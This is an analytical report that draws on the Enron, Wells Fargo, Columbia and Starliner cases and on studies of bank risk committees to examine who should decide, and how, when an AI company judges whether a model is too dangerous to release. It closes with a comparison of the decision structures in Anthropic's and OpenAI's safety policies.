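Money explains Enron better than it explains Wells Fargo's auditors. Fastow made tens of millions of dollars, and Andersen stood to lose one of its largest clients. Julian earned more than $12 million between 2012 and 2016, but the OCC concluded that its lawyers had not proved that either auditor gained financially from the misconduct. A wish to stay on good terms with powerful colleagues seems to explain the auditors' failure better, although this is an inference. If it is right, an AI company could stop paying its testers launch bonuses and still get reports that understate a model's dangers.

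Wells Fargo also shows that a good reporting line does not guarantee accurate reports. Julian could speak to the directors whenever he chose, but the OCC found that he gave them misleading information. This is consistent with the experiment by Norman and colleagues in which internal auditors gave lower risk ratings when they reported to directors. A board that wants candour probably has to ask more specific questions, such as which of the company's highest risks nobody has tested this year.

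Enron's directors, by contrast, had some of the important facts and did not use them. They learned about the conflict, the aggressive accounting and the growth of the affiliates from presentations by the executives responsible for them. From a second source, such as a private meeting with Kaminski or Bass, they could have learned that qualified people disagreed. The audit committee did offer Andersen time without managers present, but the partners who attended belonged to the team that had overruled Bass.

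### Misconduct and honest disagreement

In both cases, people hid what they knew. Branch employees knew that customers had not asked for the accounts, and Fastow knew what he was earning. Once investigators had the records, there was little left to dispute. In a dispute over a danger threshold, everyone may have the same test results and sincerely disagree about whether a model's help to a novice is "meaningful". More disclosure would not settle that disagreement, and treating the research chief as a suspected fraudster would make it harder to get honest technical advice.

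The analogy is therefore weakest for the remedies aimed at fraud. Anonymous hotlines and penalties for false statements would help if an executive suppressed a test result, but they do little when two competent biologists interpret the same result differently. Neither scandal led to a rule about whose judgement should prevail in such a disagreement.

But some of the people who contributed to these failures weren't concealing misconduct. Enron's directors openly approved Fastow's conflict because they thought the controls would work. Causey and Buy could each believe that somebody else was examining the price. At Wells Fargo, people could interpret the number of dismissals differently. Russ Anderson saw less than one firing per branch per year as a sign that the bank was catching a small number of offenders, while a critic could see 5,300 firings for the same kind of offence as evidence that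 the sales goals were causing it. Managers who benefited from the goals had a reason to prefer Anderson's interpretation, and they could sincerely believe it.

AI companies face the same difficulty when evidence can be read two ways. If testers find a dangerous ability and engineers block it with a filter, executives can conclude that the safeguard works. A sceptic would answer that the model still has the ability and may reveal it again.

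An AI company that misjudges a model may also have fewer chances to correct the mistake than the auditors and directors of Wells Fargo and Enron had. Wells Fargo's misconduct led to complaints, investigations and dismissals for years before the board understood its scale, and Enron's stock fell for months before the company went bankrupt.

### Studying only the failures

Investigators examined Enron and Wells Fargo because their internal checks failed. There was no 38-day hearing about a bank whose chief auditor reported to the directors and found the problem early. The records can therefore show how a check broke down, but not how often such checks fail.

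Enron's records alone cannot show whether using one firm for both internal and external audit makes major fraud more likely. Suppose 300 of 1,000 companies have this arrangement, and ten of the 1,000 suffer a major fraud. If three of the ten frauds happen among the 300, the rate is 1% in both groups, so the arrangement makes no difference. If six happen among the 300, the rate is 2% in that group and about 0.6% among the rest, so companies with the arrangement have about three and a half times the risk. Enron would be one of the ten companies with a major fraud in either case.

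Hindsight adds a further distortion. The Senate subcommittee's staff listed the warnings after the bankruptcy, when they knew which ones mattered. Enron's directors had heard them over three years, scattered through presentations that were mostly about other things. Directors at healthy companies also hear about aggressive accounting and disappointing investments, but nobody compiles those warnings if the company survives. To tell useful checks from useless ones, researchers have to compare many firms, including those where nothing went wrong, as the studies of bank risk committees and chief risk officers do.

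## NASA after Columbia: moving the power to refuse outside the project

NASA has rules about whose judgement prevails when qualified people disagree about a danger. They grew out of the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, which broke apart during its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. Foam insulation had come off the fuel tank during launch and struck the shuttle's wing. Engineers asked for pictures of the damage while Columbia was in orbit, but the managers of the Shuttle Program turned them down.

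The Columbia Accident Investigation Board thought NASA's culture and structure had contributed as much to the accident as the foam. Its *Report Volume I* (2003) objected that the Shuttle Program controlled the launch schedule, the budget, safety and the technical requirements, and could also waive those requirements.

### Managers who could waive their own rules

A waiver is formal permission to fly without meeting a requirement. NASA had listed 4,222 shuttle hazards that could destroy the vehicle and kill the crew, and had granted waivers for 3,233 of them. Many of the waivers were unavoidable, because NASA granted one whenever it could not redesign or replace a part. But more than 36% of the waivers had not been reviewed in ten years, and the managers responsible for them also had launch dates to meet.

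Safety staff were in a weak position to object because the programme paid for their work. NASA's programmes bought safety services from the agency's space centres, so a programme with less money could buy fewer services. One official at the Johnson Space Center in Houston represented the centre, the programme and headquarters on safety, and ran a pre-launch review that covered the official's own work.

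NASA had tried to fix this once before. After the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986, a presidential commission called for an independent safety office with direct authority across the agency. NASA created the office, but its head did not get that authority, and safety staff elsewhere still depended on the programmes for money. Congress's auditors criticised this funding arrangement in 1990, but NASA did not change it.

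During Columbia's last flight, the engineers needed pictures to show that the shuttle was in danger, but managers would not request pictures without evidence of danger. The investigators wrote that an organisation doing something this risky should have to show that it is safe, and that NASA had "inverted this burden of proof". The engineers also relied on a computer model designed for debris about 400 times smaller than the piece that hit the shuttle, and safety staff did not step in.

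The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended an independent technical authority with the sole power to waive technical standards. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly and verify for itself that a shuttle was ready to launch. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," board member Stephen Turcotte said, as quoted by Warwick. The proposed authority would have much more power than the second line in most companies, which can challenge a decision but usually cannot block it.

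The board also studied organisations that had avoided disaster, which the investigators of Enron and Wells Fargo did not. The US Navy's reactor programme, which separates technical authority from the managers responsible for cost and schedule, had run for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. The Aerospace Corporation, a government-funded research centre, independently checks Air Force launches, and 2.9% of those had failed, compared with 14.6% of commercial launches. The checks may not explain the whole gap, because the rockets, payloads and budgets may also have differed.

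### The system NASA built

NASA first proposed to follow the Navy's example by giving "technical warrants" to experts with authority across the agency, independent of the programmes' managers and funding. It later replaced this design with one closer to the practice at its Goddard Space Flight Center, where engineers work on projects but also report to a separate engineering department. *Technical Authority and Formal Dissent* (Hyde, Trenkle and Leitner, 2023), a seminar for Goddard staff, describes the change but gives little explanation for it. One plausible reason is that a few warrant holders could not have followed every project closely, whereas an engineer who works on a project every day hears about problems early. The drawback is that the engineer also becomes a colleague of the people who want to launch.

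The later system has separate technical authorities for engineering, safety and health. Their power comes from the Administrator, who heads NASA, and passes down through senior officials to named people on each project. Under NASA's requirements for space flight projects, the authorities' funding must be independent of the programmes. Managers at the space centre sign the named people's performance appraisals, so a project manager cannot punish them with a bad one.

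| Who | Power | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Project or programme manager | Runs the project and formally accepts its risks | Needs the technical authorities' agreement on residual risk |
| Technical authority | Rules on waivers of technical requirements and agrees, or refuses to agree, that a risk is acceptable | Does not control the budget or schedule |
| Astronauts | Must consent to a risk to their own safety | Cannot approve a flight by themselves |
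| Any team member | Can raise a formal dissent | Must give clear, well-supported reasons |
| Administrator | Hears the final appeal | Answers to the President |

The governance handbook that applied when Starliner flew (NASA, 2020) required three kinds of agreement to accept risk to a crew. The technical authorities had to agree on technical grounds that the risk was acceptable, the astronauts, or their official representative and supervisors, had to agree to take it, and the responsible manager had to accept it formally. An AI company can copy the first and third requirements, but it cannot ask the people whom a biological attack might kill whether they agree to take the risk.

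Anyone on a NASA team who disagrees with a decision can either support it anyway or file a formal dissent. If time permits, both sides write down the facts they agree on, their positions and their recommendations. The dispute goes to the next level of management, and the level above that is notified. The dissenter can keep appealing, up to the Administrator. The decision goes into the project's records, and NASA forbids retaliation.

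Two features of this process could weaken it. Hyde and colleagues expect a dissenter to bring data. That is reasonable, but the Columbia engineers might have been unable to do so, because their managers had refused to get the data. A dissenter sometimes needs the right to order a test as well as the right to appeal. The project manager may also "proceed at risk" during an appeal, after informing the next level up. That makes sense for a design choice that engineers can reverse before launch. An AI company that adopted the rule should exclude releases, particularly of models that users can download, because the company cannot get those back.

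The separation is also less complete than the Columbia investigators wanted. A programme manager has to agree to the appointment of the programme's engineering authority. The associate administrator oversees both the programmes and the chief engineer, so the two chains of command meet one step below the head of NASA. NASA was still working out separate funding 15 years after the accident, when it issued a decision memo approving a plan to identify a minimum set of independently funded posts and any gaps (NASA, 2018).

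### Bringing Starliner home empty

Starliner is Boeing's capsule for carrying astronauts to the International Space Station. NASA's Commercial Crew Program wanted two companies able to do this, and SpaceX was already doing so. On 5 June 2024, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams took off on Starliner's first crewed flight, which was supposed to last 8 to 14 days. Five thrusters failed as the capsule approached the station, and it could no longer move forward. Four recovered, and Starliner docked, according to The Space Review's *We failed them*, an account of NASA's later investigation.

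NASA and Boeing spent the summer testing thrusters in orbit and on the ground. On 24 August, Bill Nelson, then NASA's Administrator, announced that Starliner would return without its crew. It landed safely in September, and the astronauts came home in a SpaceX capsule the following March. NASA had decided that the thrusters' behaviour was too uncertain to justify the risk when the crew could wait for another ride. Space Daily's *Suni Williams and Butch Wilmore launched aboard Boeing’s Starliner in June 2024* (2026) explains that the agency had not concluded that Starliner would fail. The equivalent for an AI model would be a precautionary determination.

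Those debating the return included NASA's technical teams, managers from the Commercial Crew Program and Boeing. NASA and Boeing judged risk differently. Some interviewees later complained that "strong personalities" in the programme and at Boeing had presented the data too optimistically, and one compared arguing against them to "pushing a rock uphill". Some felt that NASA had to show the capsule was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show it was safe. The Columbia investigators had criticised the same reversal 21 years earlier. People yelled in meetings, and Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap* adds that colleagues berated safety engineers with their microphones muted.

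Many participants did not know who would decide on the crew's return, or when. The mission managers published no agendas, so people went to every meeting in case the decision was made there. NASA's outside safety advisers, the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, found that "risk ownership and the decision-making authority were unclear" for too long, as reported in *Safety panel says NASA should have taken Starliner incident more seriously*. NASA's existing rules on who may accept a risk to a crew had not prevented this confusion.

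The panel thought NASA should have declared a mishap or a serious close call soon after the docking, which would have made its safety office responsible for the investigation. NASA's most serious category, a Type A mishap, includes any accident that causes more than $2 million in damage. According to Astronomy, the costs were more than 100 times that figure, but NASA did not declare a mishap at the time. Jared Isaacman, who became Administrator in December 2025, blamed concern for the programme's reputation, though he was not at NASA during the flight. If he is right, a clear numerical threshold did not help, because people who cared about the programme could avoid declaring that the flight had crossed it. For much the same reason, the Columbia investigators had wanted an independent authority to decide what counted as an anomaly.

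NASA finally declared the mishap on 19 February 2026, when it published the investigation. Investigators had interviewed 66 people about how the organisation worked. They named three root causes: NASA's hands-off supervision in the programme's early years, Boeing's poor systems engineering, and a desire to have two suppliers, which led NASA to accept more risk.

They also found that NASA had agreed to fly the crew without resolving a known problem with the thrusters' exposure to heat, even though thrusters had failed on both earlier test flights. If NASA followed its own rules, its technical authorities agreed to that risk. They had the power to refuse, which would have kept the astronauts on the ground.

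The empty capsule landed safely, but its descent supported NASA's caution in August. A different thruster failed on the way down, leaving a single thruster to control movement in one direction, and a crew would have died if that one had failed too. NASA now plans to fly Starliner without astronauts first and will not put a crew on it until 2028, according to Fortune's *NASA will try again with Boeing's space capsule after an earlier mission* (2026).

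### What one agency's record can support

The shuttle program lost two crews in its first 113 flights and none in the 22 flights after Columbia. If the risk per flight had stayed the same, the chance of 22 safe flights in a row would have been (111/113)²², or about 68%, so this record is very weak evidence that NASA's reforms worked. NASA also redesigned the fuel tank and began inspecting shuttles in orbit, so any improvement in safety could be due to those changes rather than to the technical authority.

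NASA's history is better evidence of how a reform can fail than of whether it works. After Challenger, NASA created an independent safety office but left safety staff dependent on the programmes for money, and the same weakness was still there 17 years later. An AI company that appoints a chief risk officer but lets the research chief control the testing budget would repeat that mistake. With Starliner, NASA chose the cautious option despite strong opposition, but a single case cannot show how often it would do so, or whether it would have done so without the technical authorities.

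### How an AI decision differs

NASA's Starliner engineers could fire a thruster on the ground, measure how hot it got and compare the result with what happened in orbit. AI testers can run the actual model as often as they like, which the engineers could not do with a capsule docked to a space station. But the testers' evidence is less direct than a failed thruster, because a model that answers a laboratory question correctly has not made a weapon. Even a summer of thruster tests did not settle the argument about Starliner, so an AI company should expect its reviewers to disagree more often and should decide in advance how to break a tie.

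NASA also has no shareholders, but it badly wanted a second supplier and admitted that this goal had influenced engineering and operational decisions. An AI company is just as attached to its projects and has a financial stake as well. Refusing also had fairly mild consequences for NASA in August 2024, since the astronauts could stay on the station until SpaceX collected them. An AI company can keep selling its previous model while it works on safeguards, but it may lose customers to a competitor.

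The biggest practical difference between NASA and an AI company may be the supply of experts. NASA could appoint technical authorities from a large engineering workforce spread over several centres. After Columbia it also set up an engineering and safety centre that draws on specialists from across the country. An engineer who holds up one project can move to another whose managers have no reason to resent the delay. Few people can judge whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon, and many of them work for AI developers or depend on developers for access to models. A company could protect its testers' pay and give them a right of appeal, as NASA does, but the only people qualified to refuse a model's launch might still expect to work for the research chief the following year.

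## Do board risk committees and chief risk officers reduce risk?

American banks offer a much larger sample than NASA or Enron. Hundreds are publicly traded and publish detailed accounts. Since the 1990s, many have set up a board risk committee, appointed a chief risk officer, or both, so researchers can compare them with banks that did neither.

An AI company could quickly add a board risk committee or a chief risk officer. A board can create a committee in a single meeting, for example. This would be an easy reform if having a committee were enough to make banks safer. But the benefit may depend on who sits on the committee and what information they receive, in which case an AI company could create one and be no safer.

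Most of the researchers measure risk from a bank's share price, which is available every trading day. Volatility is how much the price moves from day to day. Tail risk is the average loss on the worst 5% of trading days in a year (about 13 days). Some researchers also count nonperforming loans, which borrowers have stopped repaying.

### Why risky banks may have more committees

In an invented example, 50 banks trade complicated securities and 50 make ordinary loans. Over a decade, a trading bank has a 20% chance of a disastrous loss, or 15% if it has a risk committee. A lending bank has a 4% chance, or 3% with a committee. A committee cuts the risk by a quarter at both kinds of bank. But 40 of the trading banks have a committee and only 10 of the lending banks do, because trading banks have more need of one. Disastrous losses then hit 12.6% of the banks with committees and 7.2% of the banks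 without. A researcher who compared only these two groups would wrongly conclude that committees increase risk.

Real banks do sort themselves in this way. In *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?*, Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues (2026) found that large, complex American banks and those with less capital to absorb losses were more likely to have a risk committee in 2006, before any law required one.

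Risk committees and risk officers can also look more effective than they are if cautious banks are more likely to have them. A cautious chief executive may both avoid risky loans and hire a strong risk officer, in which case the bank would have been safe without the officer. Researchers can adjust for a bank's size, capital and type of business, because banks publish these, but it is much harder to adjust for how much risk its leaders will accept.

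### Rank, pay and a line to the board

The most encouraging evidence concerns the standing of the people who manage risk. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2012) studied 72 bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks, from 1995 to 2010. In 2007 these companies held 78% of the assets in the American banking system. By 2008 all of them had a chief risk officer or an equivalent, so Ellul and Yerramilli needed a finer measure than whether a company had one.

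The index combines six facts about each bank. Four concern the chief risk officer: whether the bank had one, whether that person was an executive officer, whether they were among the five best-paid executives, and how their pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two concern the board committee that oversaw risk: whether any of its independent directors had worked in finance, and whether it met more often than the average committee.

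Banks that scored higher in 2005 and 2006 had lower tail risk, fewer nonperforming loans and better returns during the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008. Over the whole period, banks also tended to have lower tail risk in the year after a higher score. This held even when Ellul and Yerramilli compared each bank only with itself at other times, so permanent differences between banks, such as a long tradition of caution, cannot explain this result.

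However, a change in the board's appetite for risk could explain the association. After a bad year, a board may sell risky assets and promote its risk officer at the same time, which would make it look as if the promotion had reduced the risk. Ellul and Yerramilli concluded from further tests that such changes could not account for the whole association, but they accept that the two explanations are very difficult to separate.

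The index combines six facts, so it is also unclear which of them matters. Some of the pay figures are estimates, since companies have to disclose pay only for their five best-paid executives. Many banks seem to have had a risk officer without much rank. In the data, which count each bank once per year, a chief risk officer was present in about 81% of cases but was among the five best-paid executives in only about 21% of cases. In about 69% of cases, no independent director on the committee overseeing risk had experience in finance.

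The index leaves out whom the risk officer reports to. Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) examined this directly in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*. They collected data on 372 American banks for 2006 and followed their shares from July 2007 to December 2008, when the average bank lost 38% of its value. Neither having a chief risk officer on the executive board nor having a risk committee made a detectable difference to a bank's returns.

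For 85 of the banks, mostly larger ones, Aebi and colleagues also knew whom the risk officer reported to. Returns were about 24 percentage points higher where the officer reported to the board, and about 28 points lower where the officer reported to the chief executive, than at similar banks with neither reporting line.

These gaps are huge, but they come from only 13 banks. The risk officer reported to the board at seven and to the chief executive at six, so a few banks with unusual luck could have produced much of the difference. Aebi and colleagues measured what shareholders earned, not how much risk the banks took. They also could not rule out that boards with their own line to the risk officer were better in other respects. The direction of the result makes sense, because a chief executive who wants growth has a reason to discourage bad news. But Wells Fargo's chief auditor also reported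 to the board, and that did not produce candid reports.

Among the same 85 banks, having a risk committee was associated with worse returns unless the committee met often, which one set of estimates put at seven or more times a year. The average committee met about four times. Frequent meetings may be a habit of well-run banks rather than a cause of better returns. Still, a committee that meets once a quarter could easily have no meeting between an AI model's first worrying test result and its launch.

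### A law that forced banks to have committees

Congress unintentionally gave researchers a better test when it passed the Dodd-Frank Act in July 2010 in response to the financial crisis. Publicly traded bank holding companies with at least $10 billion in assets had to set up a separate risk committee that met at least quarterly and had an independent chair and at least one risk management expert. Under the rules that followed, those with at least $50 billion also needed a chief risk officer who reported to both the chief executive and the committee. Banks had until 2015 to comply.

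A legal mandate helps to separate cause from effect. If a bank sets up a risk committee only because Congress requires one, its own appetite for risk didn't drive the decision. Researchers can then check whether risk falls more at the banks that had to change than at those that already complied. Both groups go through the same recession and face the same other new rules, so those influences should roughly cancel out.

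*Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) made this comparison with data on 94 banks from 2005 to 2015. Of the 52 banks that were above the $10 billion line both when the law passed and in 2014, 38 already had a risk committee and 14 did not. Share price volatility fell sharply in both groups after the law passed. It fell slightly more at the banks that already had committees, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

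Balasubramanyan and colleagues also tested whether risk changes at the $10 billion line. A bank with $11 billion in assets is much like a bank with $9 billion, except that the law applies only to the larger one, so if committees reduce risk, risk should drop suddenly at the line. The researchers compared banks with between $3 billion and $17 billion in assets and found no significant drop.

Banks that had to appoint a chief risk officer ended up with higher volatility than the comparison predicted, by about 23% of the typical level. But there were only four such banks, and the effect disappeared when the researchers left out 2008 and 2009. The banks that already had risk officers had also become riskier than the others during the crisis, so their risk had more room to fall afterwards. The version published five years later, *Impact of risk oversight functions on bank risk* (2024), found no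 evidence of a causal effect from either the committee or the officer.

Only 14 banks were forced to add a committee, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. Balasubramanyan and colleagues could check whether a committee was separate, had an independent chair and met every quarter, but they found it impossible to judge objectively whether its members understood risk management. The study therefore counted committees of novices and experts the same, and could not test the law's expertise requirement, which might matter most.

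The mandate also provides evidence only about banks that had not wanted a committee. Many of them may have had good reason not to want one, and so may benefit less than banks that choose to have one. Balasubramanyan and colleagues say they cannot draw conclusions about banks that choose a committee freely.

### Banks that chose a committee

Stulz and colleagues followed large banks from 2003 to 2018 and tried to separate those that chose to create a risk committee from those that did so because of the law. They treated committees created before 2010 as voluntary and later ones as a response to the law. They too found no reduction in risk at the banks that waited for the law.

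Banks that set up a risk committee early had lower tail risk afterwards, meaning their worst days became milder, but their share prices were more volatile overall and they earned lower returns. During the financial crisis, large banks that had a committee in 2006 did no better than large banks without one on any measure of risk or loan losses.

Expertise on the committee had a clearer benefit. Stulz and colleagues counted a member as an expert if they had served on another company's risk committee, had been a finance chief or treasurer elsewhere, or had an MBA or a master's degree in finance. Among the early movers, an increase from no experts to half the committee was associated with a fall in nonperforming loans of 0.25% of the bank's assets. That would halve the average at banks with committees, which was about 0.5%. These banks also earned better returns for the risk they took. In a 2021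 draft, Stulz and colleagues had reported only that setting up a committee does not reduce risk on average. They added the distinction between willing and unwilling banks later.

Expertise had no significant link to tail risk, the measure closest to the catastrophes that concern an AI company. Banks that created committees after the law passed did not get the benefit either, and those with more experts on the committee had higher loan losses. Counting an MBA as expertise in risk is also generous.

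Financial knowledge elsewhere on the board may even have made banks less safe. Minton, Taillard and Williamson found, in an earlier draft of their 2014 study, that banks with more financial experts among their outside directors took more risk. Aebi and colleagues report that these banks' shares did better before the crisis and worse during it. In their own data, banks with more directors from banking and insurance also tended to have worse returns in the crisis, though the link was not always statistically significant.

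These findings are compatible if expertise makes directors better at whatever they are trying to do. A director who understands derivatives can spot a reckless trade or a profitable one. Similarly, if an AI company filled its board with machine learning researchers, they could follow the test results but would not necessarily want to delay a launch.

Stulz and colleagues also offer a theory of which companies need a risk committee. A small lender's risks show up in its ordinary accounts, which its audit committee already checks. A bank that trades derivatives relies on forecasts of possible losses, and there are no standard rules for producing them, so somebody on the board has to spend time finding out whether they are reliable. An AI developer is much closer to the bank that trades derivatives, because its directors depend on tests for dangerous abilities, and there is no agreed method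 for running those tests. It might therefore gain more from a risk committee than the banks that set one up only because Congress required it.

### What committees do with their time

Hines and Peters (2015), in *Voluntary risk management committee formation*, studied financial institutions that chose to form a risk committee between 1994 and 2008. They looked for short-term changes in risk, derivatives use and profits, and found no consistent improvement. They concluded that the committees' role was more likely symbolic, helping companies to appear responsible. The study would have missed any benefit that took several years to appear.

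Stulz and colleagues argue that risk committees do more than approve whatever managers propose. In 2017 one of them interviewed the chairs of 19 risk committees, 14 of them at banks, for more than two hours on average. The chairs dealt mainly with the chief risk officer, often by phone between meetings, and none described a chief executive getting in the way. One said that a good relationship with the risk officer meant that surprises "end up being communicated early".

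Committee chairs are unlikely to say that their role is only symbolic, however. In interviews, they rated how often they disagreed with management about risk policy at an average of 1.7, on a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (the maximum). This may be because management's policies were sensible or because the directors seldom pressed them, and the interviews don't show which.

The chairs also estimated that their committees spent more than half of their meeting time on regulatory matters, such as preparing for inspections. An AI company's committee could similarly spend its meetings confirming that staff had completed each step in the safety framework, leaving little time to discuss a strange result that no step covered.

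Appointing a chief risk officer can even lead a bank to take more risk. In *The Hazards of Expert Control*, Pernell, Jung and Dobbin (2017) give two explanations for why banks' holdings of new and untested derivatives soared after many of them had appointed chief risk officers. One is that the new officers wanted to maximise returns for a given amount of risk, and derivatives looked like a good way to do that. The other is moral licensing, in which people who have done something responsible then feel freer to take liberties. In an article from the University of Toronto, Pernell suggests that other managers saw the senior risk post as a sign that somebody else was handling risk, so they had less reason to police themselves.

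The evidence is mixed on whether appointing a chief risk officer makes other staff less careful. Balasubramanyan and colleagues found no significant increase in derivatives trading at banks that the law forced to appoint one, but they had only four banks to study. The worry still applies to an AI company, where researchers who know that a chief risk officer will rule on a model's danger may stop raising their own doubts.

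Directors outside a risk committee can relax in the same way. Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank and First Republic Bank all collapsed in 2023, and all three had separate risk committees. Richard Cassin, a writer on compliance, theorizes that the other directors probably deferred to those committees, according to *Is Deference to Risk Committees Hazardous?* (Today's General Counsel, 2023). Stulz and colleagues also list lower engagement by the rest of the board as a drawback of having a risk committee.

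But the three collapses are weak evidence that committees do harm. Stulz and colleagues found that more than 90% of large banks had a risk committee from 2014 onwards. At that rate, three large banks picked at random would all have one at least 73% of the time. JPMorgan Chase's $6 billion trading loss in 2012 is also weak evidence. Bank Director's *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer?* (2012) pointed out that the bank had both a committee and a chief risk officer at the time, but such cases show only that neither is enough to prevent large losses.

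### Having a committee and giving it influence

The table sets the main studies side by side.

| Study | Banks and period | What the researchers measured | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ellul and Yerramilli | 72 large US bank holding companies, 1995–2010 | Tail risk, bad loans, returns | Safer where risk staff had higher standing | Banks may strengthen controls and cut risk together |
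| Aebi and colleagues | 372 US banks, 85 with reporting lines, 2007–2008 | Share returns, return on equity | Better where the risk officer reported to the board | Only 13 banks with a known line to the board or chief executive |
| Hines and Peters | Financial institutions that formed committees, 1994–2008 | Short-term risk, derivatives, profits | No consistent effect | Short period; firms chose to form committees |
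| Balasubramanyan and colleagues | 94 US banks, 2005–2015 | Mainly volatility and tail risk | No evidence of an effect from the mandate | Few banks had to change; no measure of expertise |
| Stulz and colleagues | Large US banks, 2003–2018 | Volatility, tail risk, bad loans, returns | No fall in risk when forced; fewer bad loans with willing, expert committees | Willing banks may differ in other ways |

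The best-designed comparison, which is based on the mandate, does not support the claim that merely having a committee makes a company safer. The evidence that standing, reporting lines and expertise help is more encouraging, but it comes from banks that chose these arrangements, so other differences between the banks could explain the results. An AI company should give this evidence less weight.

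Studies of how well controls work, rather than which posts exist, also find a connection with risk. Using data from 2005 to 2017, Baugh, Ege and Yust found in *Internal control quality and bank risk-taking and performance* that banks that disclosed a serious weakness in their internal controls went on to take more risk, perform worse and suffer large losses more often. *Risk governance*, a study of American bank holding companies, found better performance at those whose boards had adopted formal practices for deciding how much risk to accept. Good management could explain both results, since well-run companies tend to have sound controls and clear limits.

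None of the main studies measures whether the chief risk officer could block a decision. Pay and rank are signs of influence, but a well-paid officer may still only advise, as Enron's did. The bank studies therefore provide no direct evidence on the most important choice for an AI company, which is whether the risk officer can overrule the research chief when they disagree about a finding.

### From bank losses to rare disasters

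Researchers can measure tail risk at banks because every bank has bad days every year. A catastrophe caused by an AI model might happen once in many decades or never. Suppose a company without a risk committee would have one disaster in 1,000 years of operation, and a committee would halve that rate. Balasubramanyan and colleagues had 980 yearly observations of banks, a large sample for this research. With that many observations of AI companies, they would expect about one disaster in total, too few to tell whether committees made a difference.

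AI companies would produce far less data. If committees halved the danger, twelve developers with committees would have about a 94% chance of getting through a decade with no disaster, compared with about 89% for twelve without them. Researchers could therefore learn almost nothing from a clean record in either group.

Banks are also supposed to take risks. Stulz and colleagues expect a good committee to stop a bank from taking risks that do not pay, and point out that directors who trust their risk figures may sensibly decide to take more risk. A committee could therefore do its job perfectly and leave the bank's volatility unchanged or higher, so some of the disappointing results may not be failures. This defence is less comforting for an AI company, because most of the people at risk own no shares. If its committee serves the shareholders in the same way, better information about a model's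 danger could make the directors more willing to release it.

Ordinary good governance did not protect banks from that problem. Aebi and colleagues found that banks with more independent directors did no better in the crisis, and in some comparisons did worse. They suggest that boards had pushed managers to make money for shareholders by taking risks that looked worthwhile at the time. Directors independent of the chief executive may want the launch just as much. The committee's charter would need to require them to consider harm to outsiders, and someone would have to check that they did.

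Banks do not always learn from their past losses. Ellul and Yerramilli found that the banks with the highest tail risk in the Russian financial crisis of 1998 had weaker risk management than other banks over the following decade, and did not strengthen it any faster. An AI company's committee would have to learn from smaller mistakes, such as its testers missing a dangerous ability that users later discovered.

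## What AI companies' own policies say about who decides

At Anthropic, the chief executive and one other employee judge how dangerous a model is and decide what to do about it. At OpenAI, a committee of senior staff judges the danger and the chief executive makes the final decision. Both chief executives therefore take part in safety decisions while also being responsible for revenue. Both companies also give outside directors or trustees some power to intervene.

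The table shows who formally holds each of the five powers under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force since 8 July 2026, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025. When OpenAI later added its Frontier Governance Framework to explain how it meets new legal requirements, it said the *Preparedness Framework* "remains the foundation" of its approach (OpenAI, 2026).

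| Power | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the threshold | CEO and Responsible Scaling Officer propose; the board approves after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Safety Advisory Group recommends; the CEO or a delegate decides |
| Gathering the evidence | Staff specialists, with comments from colleagues and usually outsiders | Staff; the Safety Advisory Group can ask for deeper tests |
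| Making the determination | CEO and Responsible Scaling Officer | Safety Advisory Group, subject to the CEO's final say |
| Choosing the response and accepting residual risk | CEO and Responsible Scaling Officer; in one case the board and the Trust must also approve | CEO or a delegate; the board can reverse the decision, and its safety committee can halt a release |
| Checking the process | Responsible Scaling Officer, an internal review and a yearly outside review of procedure | Safety Advisory Group; the board's safety committee can demand reports |

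### Who can change the threshold

Anthropic and OpenAI differ most clearly on who can change a threshold. Anthropic's executives need the board's approval. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews a proposed change and the CEO or a delegate decides, so the person who wants to launch a model can also change the threshold that blocks it. OpenAI's board could reverse such a change, but does not have to approve it first.

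Anthropic's thresholds have kept changing even with board approval. Between the February 2026 rewrite of its policy and July 2026, the company issued four updates. Two reworded the threshold for automated AI research, and one reworded the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic acknowledged that the research threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize", meaning that staff struggled to turn it into something they could check. The changes may well have improved the definitions, but when wording changes every couple of months, directors have a hard time noticing if a change favors the company's next model.

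Under the first version of Anthropic's policy, the board was also supposed to approve the tests in advance. Anthropic dropped this requirement in October 2024 because its most accurate tests changed too often for it to be practical. That is a fair reason, since directors are poorly placed to judge a biology test. But the change left the choice of tests to the staff, and no outside body took over the board's role.

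### Two people at Anthropic

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months on the dangers of its models and the strength of its safeguards. Staff specialists assess the risks and write a draft. Colleagues then check it for weak methods and missing evidence, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments. The draft and comments go to the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. They make what Anthropic calls the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any model development or release that depends on it.

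Anthropic's executives then promptly send their decision, the report and the internal comments to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees that elects most of the directors. Passing on the comments is a good rule because it should let directors know when qualified employees disagree, which Enron's directors seldom learned. However, Anthropic's directors receive the comments only after the executives have decided.

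Anthropic's policy has the same two people, the CEO and the officer, decide whether a model has crossed a threshold and how the company responds. If the evidence is unclear, the people who would have to defend a costly delay also decide whether the evidence calls for one. Anthropic does not explain what happens if they disagree. If both must approve, the officer can veto the CEO's decision, which would be a strong safeguard, but if the CEO's view prevails, the officer only advises.

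Anthropic doesn't issue a Risk Report with each new model. When it releases a model much more capable than its earlier ones, it must publish a separate analysis, but the steps for informing the board apply to the Risk Report, not to this analysis. For decisions between Risk Reports, the policy relies on the Responsible Scaling Officer's approval and regular briefings for the trustees. Directors can ask about a launch at any time, but the policy doesn't require executives to bring them the evidence beforehand.

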